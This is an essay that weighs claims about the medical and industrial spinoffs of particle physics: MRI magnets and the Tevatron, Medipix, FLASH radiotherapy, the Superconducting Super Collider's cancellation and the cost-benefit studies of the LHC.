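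Positron emission tomography (PET) uses radioactive atoms that emit positrons, which Carl Anderson discovered in 1932 while studying cosmic rays. Hospitals make these atoms with small cyclotrons, circular accelerators of a type that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley around 1930. A team at Washington University in St Louis built the first modern PET scanners in the mid-1970s. David Townsend and Alan Jeavons made a PET image of a mouse at CERN in 1977, so CERN contributed to PET early on but did not invent it.

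Particle physics was only one of several fields and industries that needed better crystals of the kind used in PET scanners. In the 1980s, CERN's L3 experiment ordered about 11,000 crystals of bismuth germanate, which PET scanners already used. The order gave manufacturers a reason to learn to grow the material in bulk. Many later scanners use a faster and brighter crystal, lutetium oxyorthosilicate, which Charles Melcher developed at Schlumberger, an oil services company that needed detectors for use in wells.

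### Light from bent beams

When magnets bend a beam of fast electrons, the electrons give off intense light, including X-rays. This synchrotron light is a nuisance to particle physicists because the beam loses energy, but other scientists use it to work out the structure of proteins and materials. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford began using the light from a particle collider there, and governments have since built dozens of accelerators specifically to produce it.

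The American Physical Society wrote in a letter supporting a plan for particle physics that advances from the field had been "central to the development of synchrotron light sources". That claim seems fair for light sources but is much more doubtful for MRI machines, which the same sentence also lists.

### Did particle physics give hospitals their MRI magnets?

An MRI scanner needs a strong, steady magnetic field across a patient's body. Most scanners produce it with coils of superconducting wire, which carries current without resistance when liquid helium cools it to about −269 °C.

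According to Berlincourt's *Supermagnets*, a Fermilab brochure from the early 1990s stated that MRI's underlying magnet technology "came from particle physics research". Philip Anderson, who won a Nobel Prize for work in condensed matter physics (the study of solids and liquids), found such claims galling. In a 2013 letter to APS News, he recalled hearing a senator thank a particle physicist for MRI, although Anderson and his close friends had done most of the basic research behind its magnets.

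Anderson is right about the discovery of the materials. Early superconductors stopped working in weak magnetic fields, which made them useless for strong magnets. In December 1960, John Kunzler's group at Bell Telephone Laboratories found that a compound of niobium and tin still worked at 8.8 tesla, the strongest field they could produce, according to Lee and Strauss in *Nb-Ti*.

That compound is brittle, so MRI magnets generally use a niobium-titanium alloy instead. John Hulm and Richard Blaugher tested the alloy at Westinghouse, an electrical company. Hulm had been drawing lines between pairs of elements on a periodic table, and he insisted on including this pair because the lines would then form a Union Jack. In 1962, Ted Berlincourt and Richard Hake of Atomics International showed that the alloy withstood stronger magnetic fields than any other superconductor that could easily be drawn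 into wire. None of these people was a particle physicist. Berlincourt was defending his own field's credit when he wrote to complain about Fermilab, but the dates support him.

Particle physics has a better claim to credit for developing the wire. Magnets wound from the early wires performed far worse than short samples had, because the magnetic field could shift suddenly inside a thick superconductor and heat it until it stopped superconducting. The solution was to divide the superconductor into filaments less than 0.05 mm thick, embed them in copper and twist the wire like a rope. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board began developing such wire with the manufacturer Imperial Metal Industries. The Rutherford Laboratory, which wanted the wire for an accelerator, soon joined them, and the wire was on sale by 1967. Berlincourt therefore goes too far in suggesting that builders of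 scanners and accelerators faced little risk once the first demonstrations had succeeded. Hulm himself called the early magnets "erratic toys", according to Symmetry's *Superconducting magnets*.

Fermilab contributed by getting companies to make the wire in bulk. It needed about 1,000 superconducting magnets for the Tevatron, the accelerator it completed in the early 1980s. In 1974 its staff visited the main American supplier of the alloy, and Paul Reardon is supposed to have asked the price by the ton. He reasoned that if Fermilab ordered by the pound, the company would never learn to make large quantities. At the price reported in Beam Line, about $100,000 a ton, the first order of 15,000 pounds would have cost some $750,000.

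Fermilab then sent wire companies a kit of 2,100 alloy rods in copper tubes, packed in a copper can ten inches across. The companies drew each can out into wire 0.027 inches thick. Their first results were very uneven, but by 1982 one of them, Intermagnetics General, was turning 150 cans at a time into highly uniform wire. Lee and Strauss write that the Tevatron consumed 90% of all the niobium-titanium that had ever been produced. Strauss had worked on the project as a metallurgist, but nobody in the dispute seems to deny that the order was enormous.

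Beam Line and Symmetry both exaggerate the length of wire in the magnets, stating that it would circle the Earth 2.3 times. Beam Line's own figures of 1,020 magnets with 110,400 feet of wire each give a total of about 21,000 miles, which is less than one circuit.

Accelerator research continued to improve the wire. The US Department of Energy's particle physics programme paid David Larbalestier's group at the University of Wisconsin to find out why the wire's quality was so unpredictable. The group found that the niobium and titanium were unevenly mixed, and the supplier greatly reduced the problem by turning on electromagnetic stirrers. By the late 1980s, American companies could make wire that carried over 3,000 amperes per square millimetre in a standard test, up from 1,600–1,800 in the Tevatron's time. MRI manufacturers benefited from this understanding, although they mostly wanted simpler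 wire at the lowest possible cost.

Large accelerators contributed little to the design of the MRI scanner. Edward Purcell and Felix Bloch detected the magnetic signals of atomic nuclei in the 1940s with modest equipment. In 1973 the chemist Paul Lauterbur published an image made from such signals. Air & Space Magazine's *The “Indomitable” MRI* reports that Raymond Damadian, a doctor with a rival method, wound his own superconducting magnet from about 30 miles of niobium-titanium wire. He scanned a person with it in 1977, before Fermilab's suppliers had reached full production.

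Symmetry's *Deconstruction* suggests that nobody then made superconducting coil even on the smaller scale that could benefit MRI, but somebody evidently supplied the wire for Damadian's magnet, which used about as much as one and a half Tevatron magnets. A team at the University of Aberdeen began scanning patients in 1980 with an ordinary, non-superconducting electromagnet. Superconducting magnets made MRI much better, but doctors would have had some form of it without them.

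The physicist Nicolaas Bloembergen wrote in a letter to Fermilab that MRI would be "alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed" (quoted in a reader's comment below Woit's *Anderson 90th*, 2013). He was very likely right, but Fermilab may still have made good scanners available sooner. *Beam Line* is more careful than Fermilab's brochure was. It concedes that "High-energy physics did not invent MRI" and argues that the Tevatron got the wire industry ready for it.

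Carl Rosner, the president of Intermagnetics General, is the best witness for that claim because he also criticized Fermilab. He said that the laboratory had "helped us enormously" by forcing his company to learn faster. But Fermilab bought the alloy itself, so the wire companies could not add a profit on their most expensive material, and it shared what it learnt about making the wire with everyone, including foreign competitors. Rosner believed that this left American firms poorly placed when the MRI market took off in the 1980s. Patients had less reason to object, since the sharing probably increased competition and made scanners cheaper.

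Without the Tevatron, MRI companies would have had to pay for this learning themselves, and they had plenty of reason to do so. By 2013, MRI accounted for about €3.5 billion a year of the market for superconducting products, compared with just under €1 billion for large laboratories, according to CERN Courier. A delay of one to three years seems plausible, though this is a guess. Under the timing formula with a 3% discount rate, the Tevatron would then get credit for 3–8.5% of the value that superconducting magnets added to MRI. Several other institutions have claims to the remaining credit. The University of Illinois, for example, states in Grainger College of Engineering's *Throwback* that MRI is only possible because of nuclear physics research done there in 1950.

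### Medipix and CERN's licence income

CERN's Medipix chips are a more recent and better documented example. CERN developed them from electronics for tracking particles in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). An ordinary digital X-ray detector adds up the energy that reaches each pixel, whereas a Medipix chip counts photons one at a time, which removes most of the electronic noise. It can also sort the photons by energy, which helps to tell materials apart. Companies and researchers use the chips in medical scanners and in radiation monitors on the International Space Station, and to check whether paintings are genuine.

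About 30 commercial licences are active, according to Rosemberg and colleagues. Over the past decade they have earned CERN more than 5 million Swiss francs, on estimated sales of more than 100 million. That is a small business for medical imaging. In 2021 Siemens won American approval for the first CT scanner that counts X-rays individually, which used Siemens's own detector. Siemens may still have learnt from CERN, because it is among the companies whose patents drew on Medipix publications.

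CERN's income from all its intellectual property came to 26.1 million francs between 2007 and 2024, or about 1.5 million a year. This is roughly 0.1% of what its member states contribute. Rosemberg and colleagues used it to estimate how much companies had sold. They assumed that companies paid CERN 2% of their revenue, the rate that CERN (2025) charges start-ups on sales above a million francs a year:

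26.1 million ÷ 18 years ÷ 0.02 = 72.5 million francs a year

They call this a minimum because start-ups pay nothing on their first million. But the Medipix figures imply a rate of about 5%, which would lower the estimate to 29 million. Both estimates measure revenue, and the benefit to society could be larger or smaller.

Licence income also excludes the value of anything CERN gives away. White Rabbit, a system that CERN and its partners developed for its accelerators, synchronises clocks on a fibre-optic network to within a billionth of a second. The design is open to everyone. Financial exchanges use it to record the exact time of trades, but its value to them isn't included in the 26.1 million.

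CERN signed 89 contracts to transfer technology or expertise in 2025, up from 24 in 2011. The 2025 contracts included 32 for joint research and 28 licences. The partners included 63 companies but only three hospitals or biomedical institutes. Eight start-ups, which had raised just over €5 million between them, joined CERN's support programme that year. These figures show that CERN is putting more effort into technology transfer, but a contract may not lead to a valuable product.

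Rosemberg and colleagues found that 27 companies linked to CERN had raised $3.8 billion since 2008. According to a footnote, $2.5 billion of this is a single loan raised in 2024 by Novartis, the Swiss drug company, which had bought a CERN spinoff seven years earlier. Few people would call Novartis a CERN start-up, and without that loan the total is $1.3 billion. CERN's press release puts the largest deal at 2.4 billion francs but doesn't mention Novartis.

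Even the smaller total can't all be due to CERN. Of 21 start-ups that answered a survey, only 10% said CERN's technology accounted for three-quarters or more of the value added in their business.

### Radiotherapy in a tenth of a second

FLASH radiotherapy delivers a whole dose in a fraction of a second, instead of over minutes. In animal studies, this has damaged healthy tissue less while still attacking the tumour. Nobody yet knows how well the advantage carries over to patients. A patient with skin cancer received the treatment in 2019, according to CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne.

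Deep tumours are difficult to reach. Electrons from an ordinary hospital linac have energies of up to about 20 million electronvolts (MeV) and penetrate only a few centimetres. CERN, CHUV and the company THERYQ are developing a machine that accelerates electrons to 100–200 MeV. It should reach tumours 20 cm deep and deliver the dose in less than a tenth of a second, according to CERN's *Construction of FLASH facility starts at the Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV)*. Its technology comes from research for the Compact Linear Collider (CLIC), which is designed to accelerate particles to high energies over a short distance.

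CERN Courier reported that the first clinical trials were planned for 2025. That date evidently slipped, because THERYQ scheduled what it called the world's first device of this kind for late 2026 at the Gustave Roussy cancer centre in France, according to Jotup's *THERYQ and Gustave Roussy have been selected*. Doctors also lack a way to check the dose inside the body during such a short treatment. Terapet, a CERN spinoff, started a project on that problem in April 2026, according to BioAlps' *Terapet Launches FLASHVIVO to Enable Real-Time Verification in FLASH Therapy* (2026).

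Other doctors are trying FLASH without CERN's technology. *First-in-human e-Flash radiotherapy using a modified conventional C-arm linear accelerator* (Von der Grün, Dal Bello and colleagues, 2026) describes treating a patient with a converted hospital linac. CERN's credit therefore depends on how much FLASH helps people with deep tumours, and on whether proton machines, which can also reach those tumours, work equally well.

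### Small machines and giant ones

Most of the medical value in these cases goes back to machines that were tiny by today's standards. Lawrence's first cyclotron was less than five inches across. Stanford's doctors treated their first patient with a linear accelerator ten years before SLAC's two-mile accelerator opened. The small accelerators that chip makers use for ion implantation, which shoots atoms into silicon, also descend from early nuclear physics.

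Hospitals have little use for the energies that physicists now pursue. Proton therapy needs about 250 MeV, which Berkeley's accelerators had exceeded by 1950. The LHC gives each proton 6.8 million MeV, about 27,000 times as much, and a proton with that energy would pass through the patient. The success of hospital accelerators is a good argument for having funded nuclear physics in the 1930s and 1940s, but it is weak evidence that a larger collider would be as useful to medicine.

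Supporters of a new collider have better evidence in the Tevatron, Medipix and White Rabbit. In each case, a large project needed something that nobody could supply, and others found uses for it. But size alone does not create such a need. By the time CERN built the LHC, niobium-titanium wire was so mature that it required little further development, according to Lee and Strauss. Wire makers therefore probably learned less from the LHC than from the Tevatron, although the LHC was much larger. Supporters could more plausibly claim that a new collider would repeat what the Tevatron did if its magnets required a new superconductor.

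The accelerator technology in the FLASH project came from designing and testing parts for CLIC, a collider that CERN has not built and may never build. If FLASH succeeds, it will be good evidence for the value of research on accelerators, but CERN will have obtained that by-product without paying to build the collider.

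## The Superconducting Super Collider: by-products promised and funding lost

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was meant to succeed the Tevatron as America's most powerful particle accelerator. Its supporters told Congress that it would benefit medicine and industry, as they believed the Tevatron had. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion. Several of the physicists who disputed the spinoff claims were leading experts on superconductors, so these claims got closer scrutiny than most.

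### The machine and its price

The design called for about 10,000 superconducting magnets in an oval tunnel 53 miles around, near Waxahachie, Texas. The magnets would steer two beams of protons in opposite directions and make them collide inside detectors. Each beam would have an energy of 20 trillion electronvolts, about 22 times that of a Tevatron beam.

Physicists mainly wanted to find the Higgs boson, a particle that nobody had yet observed. The Standard Model, their theory of particles and forces, needed something like it to explain why other particles have mass. The theory also contains many numbers that physicists can measure but not explain, and they hoped experiments at higher energies would provide clues.

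The Department of Energy, which ran the project, at first expected it to cost $4.4 billion in 1988 dollars, or $5.3 billion with inflation during construction (Webre 1988, *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*). Congress accepted a total of $5.9 billion in 1989, as the historian Kevles recounts in *Good-bye to the SSC*. Design changes raised the estimate to $8.25 billion by 1991. In June 1993, *Federal Research*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put it at more than $11 billion.

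Comparing $4.4 billion with $11 billion overstates the increase in estimated cost, because only the first figure leaves out inflation. With inflation included, the estimate roughly doubled, from $5.3 billion to $11 billion. The last increase also came more from how the government paid for the machine than from the machine itself. The 1991 estimate had left out $1.2 billion that the department expected others to provide, and limits on yearly funding added another $1.6–2.4 billion by prolonging construction.

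Webre had warned Congress to expect something like this. The department had built four accelerators in the 1980s, and their costs had risen by an average of 46% after inflation. Two of the four had stayed close to budget, but one stage of the Tevatron had cost more than twice its original estimate.

### Cancer treatment, trains and jobs

Leon Lederman, the director of Fermilab, told Congress that the main reason to build the SSC was curiosity. He and other supporters also promised practical benefits. They said that a centre at the site would treat cancer patients with protons from one of the SSC's small injector accelerators, and that better superconductors would help to generate power and levitate trains. They also cited the computer methods that physicists had developed for sorting through huge amounts of data.

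Lederman testified that magnet research for Fermilab and other accelerators had "enabled" MRI, a claim that gives physicists more credit than the history of the magnets supports. W. Henson Moore, the deputy secretary of energy, went further and credited MRI to work on the SSC's own magnets. That can't be right, because hospitals already had about 2,000 MRI scanners in 1988, when only two of the department's eight full prototypes of the SSC's main magnet had been even partly successful.

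The promised jobs were easier to believe in than the by-products. Supporters expected the SSC to bring 5,000 to 8,000 jobs to the area where it was built, and more than half the states took steps to compete for the site, a contest that the New Republic called "quark barrel politics". By 1993 the project had awarded about 20,000 contracts. Representatives from Texas and California, where defence cuts had hurt employers, said that the project was giving military contractors civilian work.

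Supporters also appealed to national leadership, since CERN was overtaking American laboratories. Lederman thought the SSC would restore the country's "national pride and technological self-confidence". In the House debate of June 1993, Vic Fazio of California said that the history of particle physics showed "beyond a doubt that the payoffs from the SSC will be enormous", as FYI's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993) records. (FYI is the American Institute of Physics' bulletin on science policy.)

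### What the Congressional Budget Office expected

Webre's study, published by Congress's non-partisan analysis agency, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), gave Congress good reason to doubt such forecasts five years before Fazio spoke. Webre thought the SSC unlikely to lead to "more than one or two major technological developments", if any. Congress could still reasonably expect science as a whole to repay its cost, but had much less reason to expect this of a single project.

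Webre based this judgement on earlier government programmes. Federal agencies had done most to create new industries when they needed a technology themselves and bought a large share of the early output, as they did with computer chips. The SSC would be that kind of customer only for superconducting magnets. Its computer network would use ordinary commercial equipment, so the project was no more likely to advance computing than any other large laboratory.

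American companies were making 400 to 600 superconducting magnets a year, and the SSC needed 10,000 within about five years. Webre worked out how much this experience might lower the price. Labour accounted for about 17% of a magnet's cost, and expenses such as rejects and storage for another 10%. If manufacturers learnt to cut both by a fifth, magnets would become 5.4% cheaper:

0.20 × (17% + 10%) = 5.4%

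Superconducting cable accounted for a further 30% of a magnet's cost, and about half of the cable's cost was for things other than raw materials. Cutting that half by an extra 20–40% would lower the price of a magnet by another 3–6%. Webre put the total saving at 10–15%, although these figures add up to only 8–11%, and thought even 10–15% was too little to create many new uses.

By a rough calculation, this would pay for only a small part of the SSC. Each of its main magnets would cost about $104,000. If the magnets that companies were already making cost about the same, a 15% saving on 600 of them a year would be worth about $9 million. Even if that saving continued every year forever, its present value at a 3% discount rate would be about $310 million, or 7% of the original $4.4 billion. Some of the companies' magnets may have cost several times as much, but the saving would still fall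 well short.

The orders could even have harmed the magnet makers, who would have had to expand enormously for a few years and then either find other buyers for the extra capacity or shrink again. Webre also did not expect the work to help with the newly discovered ceramic superconductors, which work at higher temperatures and seemed to have many more possible uses. The SSC's wire depended on precise metalworking, and ceramics need different handling.

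Supporters also had evidence from CERN that looked stronger. A House committee reprinted a 1984 CERN study in the record of its 1987 hearings on the SSC. For the study, CERN had asked managers at 160 suppliers how much extra business their CERN contracts had brought them. The study concluded that every franc CERN spent on high-technology goods led to three francs of sales to other customers.

Webre's main objection was that the study counted all of these sales as new to the economy, when many probably came at the expense of other firms. For example, one supplier used its CERN contracts to get into a trade association and then won more orders, which might otherwise have gone to its competitors. Sales are also a poor measure of benefit, because a company has to spend much of the money on wages and materials.

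Webre accepted that the Tevatron had made MRI scanners possible, but the CBO study noted that spending a similar amount on other technological research might produce substantial advances too. The SSC's critics within physics made this their main argument.

### Philip Anderson's comparison

Philip Anderson was a physicist in condensed matter, the field that studies such things as semiconductors and superconductors. In 1989 he told Congress that, dollar for dollar, he and his colleagues in the field "have spun off a lot more billions than the particle physicists", and promised that they would keep doing so. He also complained that particle physics received about ten times as much money per researcher as other fields of physics.

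The transistor makes Anderson's claim about the past plausible. But a field's average past return doesn't show what it would produce with more money, and several hundred million dollars a year would have been a very large increase for researchers who mostly work in small groups. On the other hand, many good scientific projects were waiting for funds. In 1988 the National Institutes of Health could pay for only a third of the new grant applications that had passed review. The SSC was expected to cost about $600 million a year during its main construction period.

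Other Nobel laureates supported Anderson. Nicolaas Bloembergen testified in 1991 that accelerators were not the main source of superconducting magnets or of MRI. Robert Schrieffer, who shared a Nobel Prize for explaining superconductivity, called himself a "loyal opponent" of the SSC. He thought giving up particle physics would be "totally unacceptable" but that this machine cost too much. Anderson was angrier and accused energy officials of "deliberately misleading Congress and the public with these false claims".

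These critics also had an interest in the outcome. A 1990 law limited growth in the part of the federal budget that included research, so money for the SSC could easily mean less for their own laboratories. That is a reason to check their claims as well as Lederman's, but their account of where MRI came from is more accurate than his.

### Weinberg's case for knowledge and Lederman's reply

Steven Weinberg made a case for the SSC that didn't depend on spinoffs. Weinberg, who had helped devise the part of the Standard Model that requires the Higgs boson, told Congress and the public that physicists were "desperate" for the machine because they were "stuck". Without results at higher energies, they could not get much closer to what he called a final theory, one that would account for every known force and particle.

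Anyone who accepts this argument can support the SSC without believing that it will improve medical care. But Anderson disputed this argument too. He held that the laws of solid matter are as fundamental as those of particles, because a large collection of atoms follows laws that nobody could in practice work out from the behavior of a single particle. If he was right, Congress could also buy fundamental knowledge for less money in other fields.

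The United States also had a cheaper way to look for the Higgs boson. In 1988 Webre estimated that it could join CERN in building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) for $600 million to $1 billion, at least $3.5 billion less than the SSC would cost. But the LHC would reach lower energies, needed magnets stronger than anyone could yet make, and might never be built. CERN did build it, and physicists there found the Higgs boson in 2012. Even so, the SSC would not necessarily have been a waste, since it might have found the particle years earlier and could have searched at energies the LHC can't reach.

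Lederman replied to Anderson's June 1987 article. In *The SSC Deserves Better Criticism*, he pointed out that every major project, including the pyramids and the Panama Canal, has had critics. He added that Anderson had also opposed building Fermilab, and that "History has shown all of his projections to be wrong."

If Lederman was right about that, legislators had some reason to discount Anderson's predictions about particle physics. But Anderson's later testimony compared the practical returns of two fields, and semiconductor research could have produced more applications for the same money even if Fermilab was a great scientific success.

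### Why Congress cancelled it

Accounts disagree about the date and count of the decisive House vote. APS's *October 1993*, a short history from the American Physical Society, gives 283 to 143 on 27 October. Voteview's roll-call data, *103rd Congress > House > Vote 495*, give 282 to 143 on 19 October. The official index to the Congressional Record, govinfo's *Slattery, Jim (a Representative from Kansas)*, also dates Slattery's motion to 19 October. House and Senate negotiators agreed two days later to end the project. According to ProPublica, the House approved their bill on 26 October, which may explain why some accounts give a later date.

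Opponents mentioned the rising cost more than anything else, and it is the best-documented cause. But the House's main votes on the SSC suggest that it was not the only one:

| House vote | Estimated cost | For cutting or ending the SSC | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | $5.9 billion | 93 | 330 |
| 1991 | $8.25 billion | 165 | 251 |
| June 1992 | $8.3 billion | 232 | 181 |
| October 1993 | over $11 billion | 282 | 143 |

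The estimate hardly changed between 1991 and 1992, yet the House went from supporting the SSC by 86 votes to opposing it by 51. The Senate saved the project in 1992 and in September 1993 voted 57 to 42 to keep it, but gave in after the House's last vote.

There is also good evidence that poor management hurt the project. A February 1993 GAO report found it over budget and behind schedule. FYI's *Looking Back* (1993) reports that officials could not show the House an accounting system that tracked spending accurately. John Dingell, who held a hearing on the subject in June, ranked the SSC "among the worst projects we have seen" for contract mismanagement. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported the project, thought the questionable spending was small but did great damage because it was almost the only part of the project that members of Congress could understand.

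The federal deficit was then about $300 billion a year, and Fred Upton of Michigan called the super collider "a want, not a need". Many of the 113 new House members had promised voters that they would cut spending, and the newcomers opposed the SSC by 81 to 32. Longer-serving members also voted against it, by 200 to 111, so it would have lost without the newcomers. Many liberals objected for a different reason, that Congress would be paying for a collider while cutting social programmes.

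Kevles puts more weight on the end of the Cold War. After the atomic bomb, legislators had funded particle physics partly in case it produced another discovery that mattered to national security. Dave Durenberger, a Republican senator from Minnesota, said he would have kept funding the SSC if the country had still faced a rival like the Soviet Union and the machine had improved national security. By then, GAO had reported that no direct security benefit was likely. Kevles's explanation fits the timing well, since the Soviet Union broke up between the 1991 and 1992 votes. But a recession was also hurting the economy in those years, and few members were as explicit as Durenberger about their reasons.

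The project also attracted little foreign money. The Reagan and Bush administrations had promised that a third of the construction cost, $2.7 billion by 1992, would come from outside the federal government. Texas had offered $1 billion. Other countries were supposed to supply the remaining $1.7 billion, but by then only India had pledged anything, $50 million worth of equipment and other help. Opponents in the House stressed this shortfall. The Senate had never cared as much about it, and Kevles considers it far less important than the project's lack of a national purpose or wide local benefits.

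The evidence is weakest for the claim that the SSC lost a direct competition with the space station. The House saved the station by a single vote in June 1993, the same week it voted to end the SSC, but the two projects were in separate spending bills. According to FYI, the results differed because the station supported many more jobs and spread them more widely. Most of the money for SSC contracts went to five states, and Slattery told the House that most states would pay far more for the machine than they would get back. The competition for the site may have further weakened support for the SSC, since the losing states no longer had much reason to back the winner.

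### What difference the spinoff claims made

Nothing in this record shows that the spinoff claims caused the SSC's defeat. In June 1989, when the House backed the project by 330 to 93, supporters were already making broad claims for its practical uses, especially in medicine, according to The Scientist's *SSC Debate*. Opponents replied that smaller projects were more likely to benefit society. Both sides were still making much the same arguments when the SSC lost four years later, so something else must have changed most of the votes.

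The claims may still have done some harm. Sherwood Boehlert of New York, who led the opposition with Slattery, complained about unwarranted predictions of spinoffs, among other things, and joked that the SSC would not cure cancer or baldness. But about 70 members would have had to change sides to reverse the final vote, and exaggerated claims about MRI seem unlikely to have lost the project that many votes.

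Supporters may have done more damage by presenting spinoffs as an advantage over other countries. Members of Congress wanted foreign governments to help pay for the SSC but didn't want to share its technology or jobs with them. Japan had little reason to contribute to a machine that American politicians were promoting as a way to compete with Japan. Even without this conflict, other countries probably couldn't have contributed the full $1.7 billion, since Webre had found in 1988 that the hoped-for contributions were more than their particle physics budgets could cover.

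The practical promises could be compared with cheaper ways to get the same things. Once Lederman and Moore had cited MRI, Anderson and Bloembergen could fairly ask which kind of research had contributed most to it. The comparison with cheaper alternatives was especially relevant to the planned cancer centre because it needed only a small accelerator, not a 53-mile ring. Workers finished the building for that accelerator after the cancellation, and in 1995 Kevles still expected the accelerator to supply protons for treating patients. The equipment was later sold, according to the American Physical Society's history.

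Anderson's comparison assumed, however, that Congress would give the money to better research if it didn't build the SSC. Congress instead turned that year's $640 million for the project into a fund for closing it down, and the society's history reports that other fields of physics got no increase as a result. For a legislator in 1993, the realistic alternative to the SSC was probably a slightly smaller deficit, so even if Anderson was right about which research yields more, that was not necessarily a good reason to cancel the machine.

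The space station's supporters also promised new technology, medical advances and jobs. The station survived and the SSC did not, so such promises alone were not enough to save a project or to doom one. The promise of jobs probably helped the station, but mainly because so many members of Congress had some of those jobs in their own districts.

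## Cost-benefit studies of the Large Hadron Collider and its proposed successor

Supporters of the SSC promised by-products without estimating their total value. In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, a team in Milan (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) compared the costs and benefits to society of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) from 1993, when construction began, to 2025, when CERN then planned to close it. They calculated an expected gain of €2.9 billion and about a 90% chance that the benefits exceed the costs. The European Investment Bank's university research programme sponsored the work.

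### How the model works

The model is a social cost-benefit analysis with 2013 as its base year and a discount rate of 3%. Money spent before 2013 counts for more than its face value, so €100 spent in 1993 counts as €181. The table shows the average results. Its split of technology benefits into software and suppliers' profits is calculated from percentages in the paper.

| Item | Billions of euros | Share of costs |
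|---|---|---|
| Training of young researchers | 5.5 | 41% |
| Free software | 3.3 | 24% |
| Suppliers' extra profits | 2.0 | 15% |
| Non-use value | 3.2 | 24% |
| Visits, media and other culture | 2.1 | 16% |
| Scientific publications | 0.3 | 2% |
| **Total benefits** | **16.4** | **121%** |
| **Total costs** | **13.5** | **100%** |
| **Net present value** | **2.9** | **21%** |

The training item is the extra pay that about 36,800 young researchers can expect over their careers. Non-use value is what people would pay for something to exist even if they never use it. Here it is what they would pay for the knowledge that the LHC produces.

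Most of these amounts are uncertain, so Florio and his co-authors gave 19 of the quantities behind them a range of possible values. For example, a euro of high-technology orders from CERN might lead to between €1.40 and €4.20 of extra sales to other customers, with values near the middle more likely than the extremes. They drew a value at random for each quantity, calculated the net present value, and repeated this 10,000 times. The benefits exceeded the costs in slightly more than 90% of the runs.

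That percentage allows for errors in the inputs but not in the method. For example, all 10,000 runs included non-use value and used the same method to value the software.

The model also leaves out most of the science. It assigns no value to future practical uses of the LHC's discoveries, because nobody can predict them, and this probably makes the collider look worse than it is. It leaves out LHC scientists' papers and salaries too, on the assumption that the papers are worth exactly what the scientists' time costs. This could bias the result in either direction. About 10,000 scientists work on the experiments at any one time. If each of them costs €60,000 a year, their time costs €600 million a year, and five years of it would cost more than the whole expected gain. The assumption may be reasonable, but it rules out the possibility that these people could have done something more valuable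 elsewhere.

### One free program and two minutes of news

GEANT4 is a computer program that simulates how particles pass through matter. Physicists, space agencies and medical researchers use it. It cost about €35 million to develop. Florio and colleagues valued it at about €2.8 billion, which is 80 times its development cost and almost as much as the entire expected gain in their study.

They based this figure on what other organisations would have had to spend on a similar program. They identified about 50 research centres, space agencies and firms that use GEANT4 routinely, and credited those that had not helped to develop it with saving its full development cost. But a space agency that could not get GEANT4 might have shared the cost of a replacement, bought something simpler or done without, rather than spend €35 million on its own version. The study also left out a substantial number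 of hospitals that use the program, so the true value could still be large. But it is very uncertain, and the simulation allowed it to vary by only 30% in either direction.

For the culture item, the study assumes that about 500 million people spent two minutes each on news of the LHC's first run in 2008, and another two minutes on news of the Higgs boson in 2012. At about €17 an hour, the study values that time at roughly €570 million in total. People who chose to read the news presumably found it worth two minutes, but they also gave up those two minutes, so they gained only the amount by which the news was worth more to them than the time. The same objection applies to visitors to CERN, whose visits the study values by their travel costs.

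### What CERN's suppliers gained

The 1984 survey of CERN's suppliers that Webre criticised was one of several since the 1970s. Florio and colleagues list CERN surveys that found extra sales of 3 francs per franc of orders in 1975, 1.2 in 1982 and 3 in 1984. Estimates from surveys of the European Space Agency's contractors ranged from 1.5 to 4.5.

The LHC study improved on this by counting profits instead of sales, which deals with one of Webre's objections to the 1984 survey. CERN's experts rated a sample of 300 orders on a five-point scale, from standard products to items at the frontier of technology that CERN had helped to design. From these ratings the study estimated that 35% of CERN's purchases, and 58% of those by the LHC's experiments, were high-technology. It then multiplied the value of these purchases by 3 for the extra sales and by 13.1% for the average profit margin of similar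 companies:

€100 of orders × 3 × 0.131 = €39 of extra profit

This probably still overstates the gain. The study measures the profit margin before deducting the wear on machines and buildings. It also doesn't subtract the profits that competitors lost when CERN's suppliers won customers from them, which was Webre's main objection. The formula also makes benefits rise in proportion to spending, so if a magnet costs CERN twice as much as planned, the estimated benefit to its supplier doubles.

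The multiplier of 3 comes from what managers said, and they could not easily know which customers they would have won without CERN.

Later researchers also checked the suppliers' accounts. The Milan team's study of the LHC's upgrade drew on an analysis of company accounts before and after the first CERN contract, a survey of more than 650 suppliers, and 28 case studies, according to CERN Courier's *LHC upgrade brings benefits beyond physics* (2018). Accounts are more reliable than managers' memories, but a company that grows after its first CERN order may have been growing already, or its whole industry may have been growing at the time.

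The 2026 assessment by Rosemberg and colleagues deals with some of this by using a comparison group. The researchers matched 815 new suppliers with other companies by country, detailed industry, type of company and size in the year before the first order. The suppliers' turnover rose by 14% and their employment by 13%, so turnover per employee hardly changed. Kantor and Whalley found much the same for NASA's contractors, which grew without becoming detectably more productive. But CERN's suppliers also increased their stock of patents by 15%, usually after about four years, so some of them may have learnt things that had not yet affected their sales.

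Matching can't remove every difference between the two groups. Two engineering firms of the same size may differ greatly in ambition and skill, and the better one is more likely to seek out CERN and win an order. A company could also enter the sample with a single order of just over 10,000 francs. If a firm with sales of 5 million francs grew by 14% after an order that small, its annual sales rose by 700,000 francs, and the order is unlikely to have caused most of that. The firm might have won new customers by telling them that it supplied CERN, but it might also have grown without the order.

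The same assessment used a survey by CERN's own procurement group, in which 73% of suppliers reported higher sales and 48% reported new products. Only 502 of the 1,569 invited suppliers answered, and companies that gained nothing from CERN probably had less interest in answering.

### What students would pay for a discovery

Knowing that the Higgs boson exists has no market price, so the economists asked 1,027 university students in Milan, Exeter, Paris and A Coruña what they would pay for such research. The students first read a one-page summary of Wikipedia's article on the LHC. Among other things, they then said whether they would pay nothing, €0.50, €1 or €2 a year for 30 years towards its research. About 73% chose to pay something.

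The study applied this share to all adults with a university-level education in CERN's member states, and added 21% for people in other countries. In the simulation, the average person willing to pay would give about €1.37 a year, or €41 over 30 years. The total of €3.2 billion therefore represents hypothetical payments by about 78 million people.

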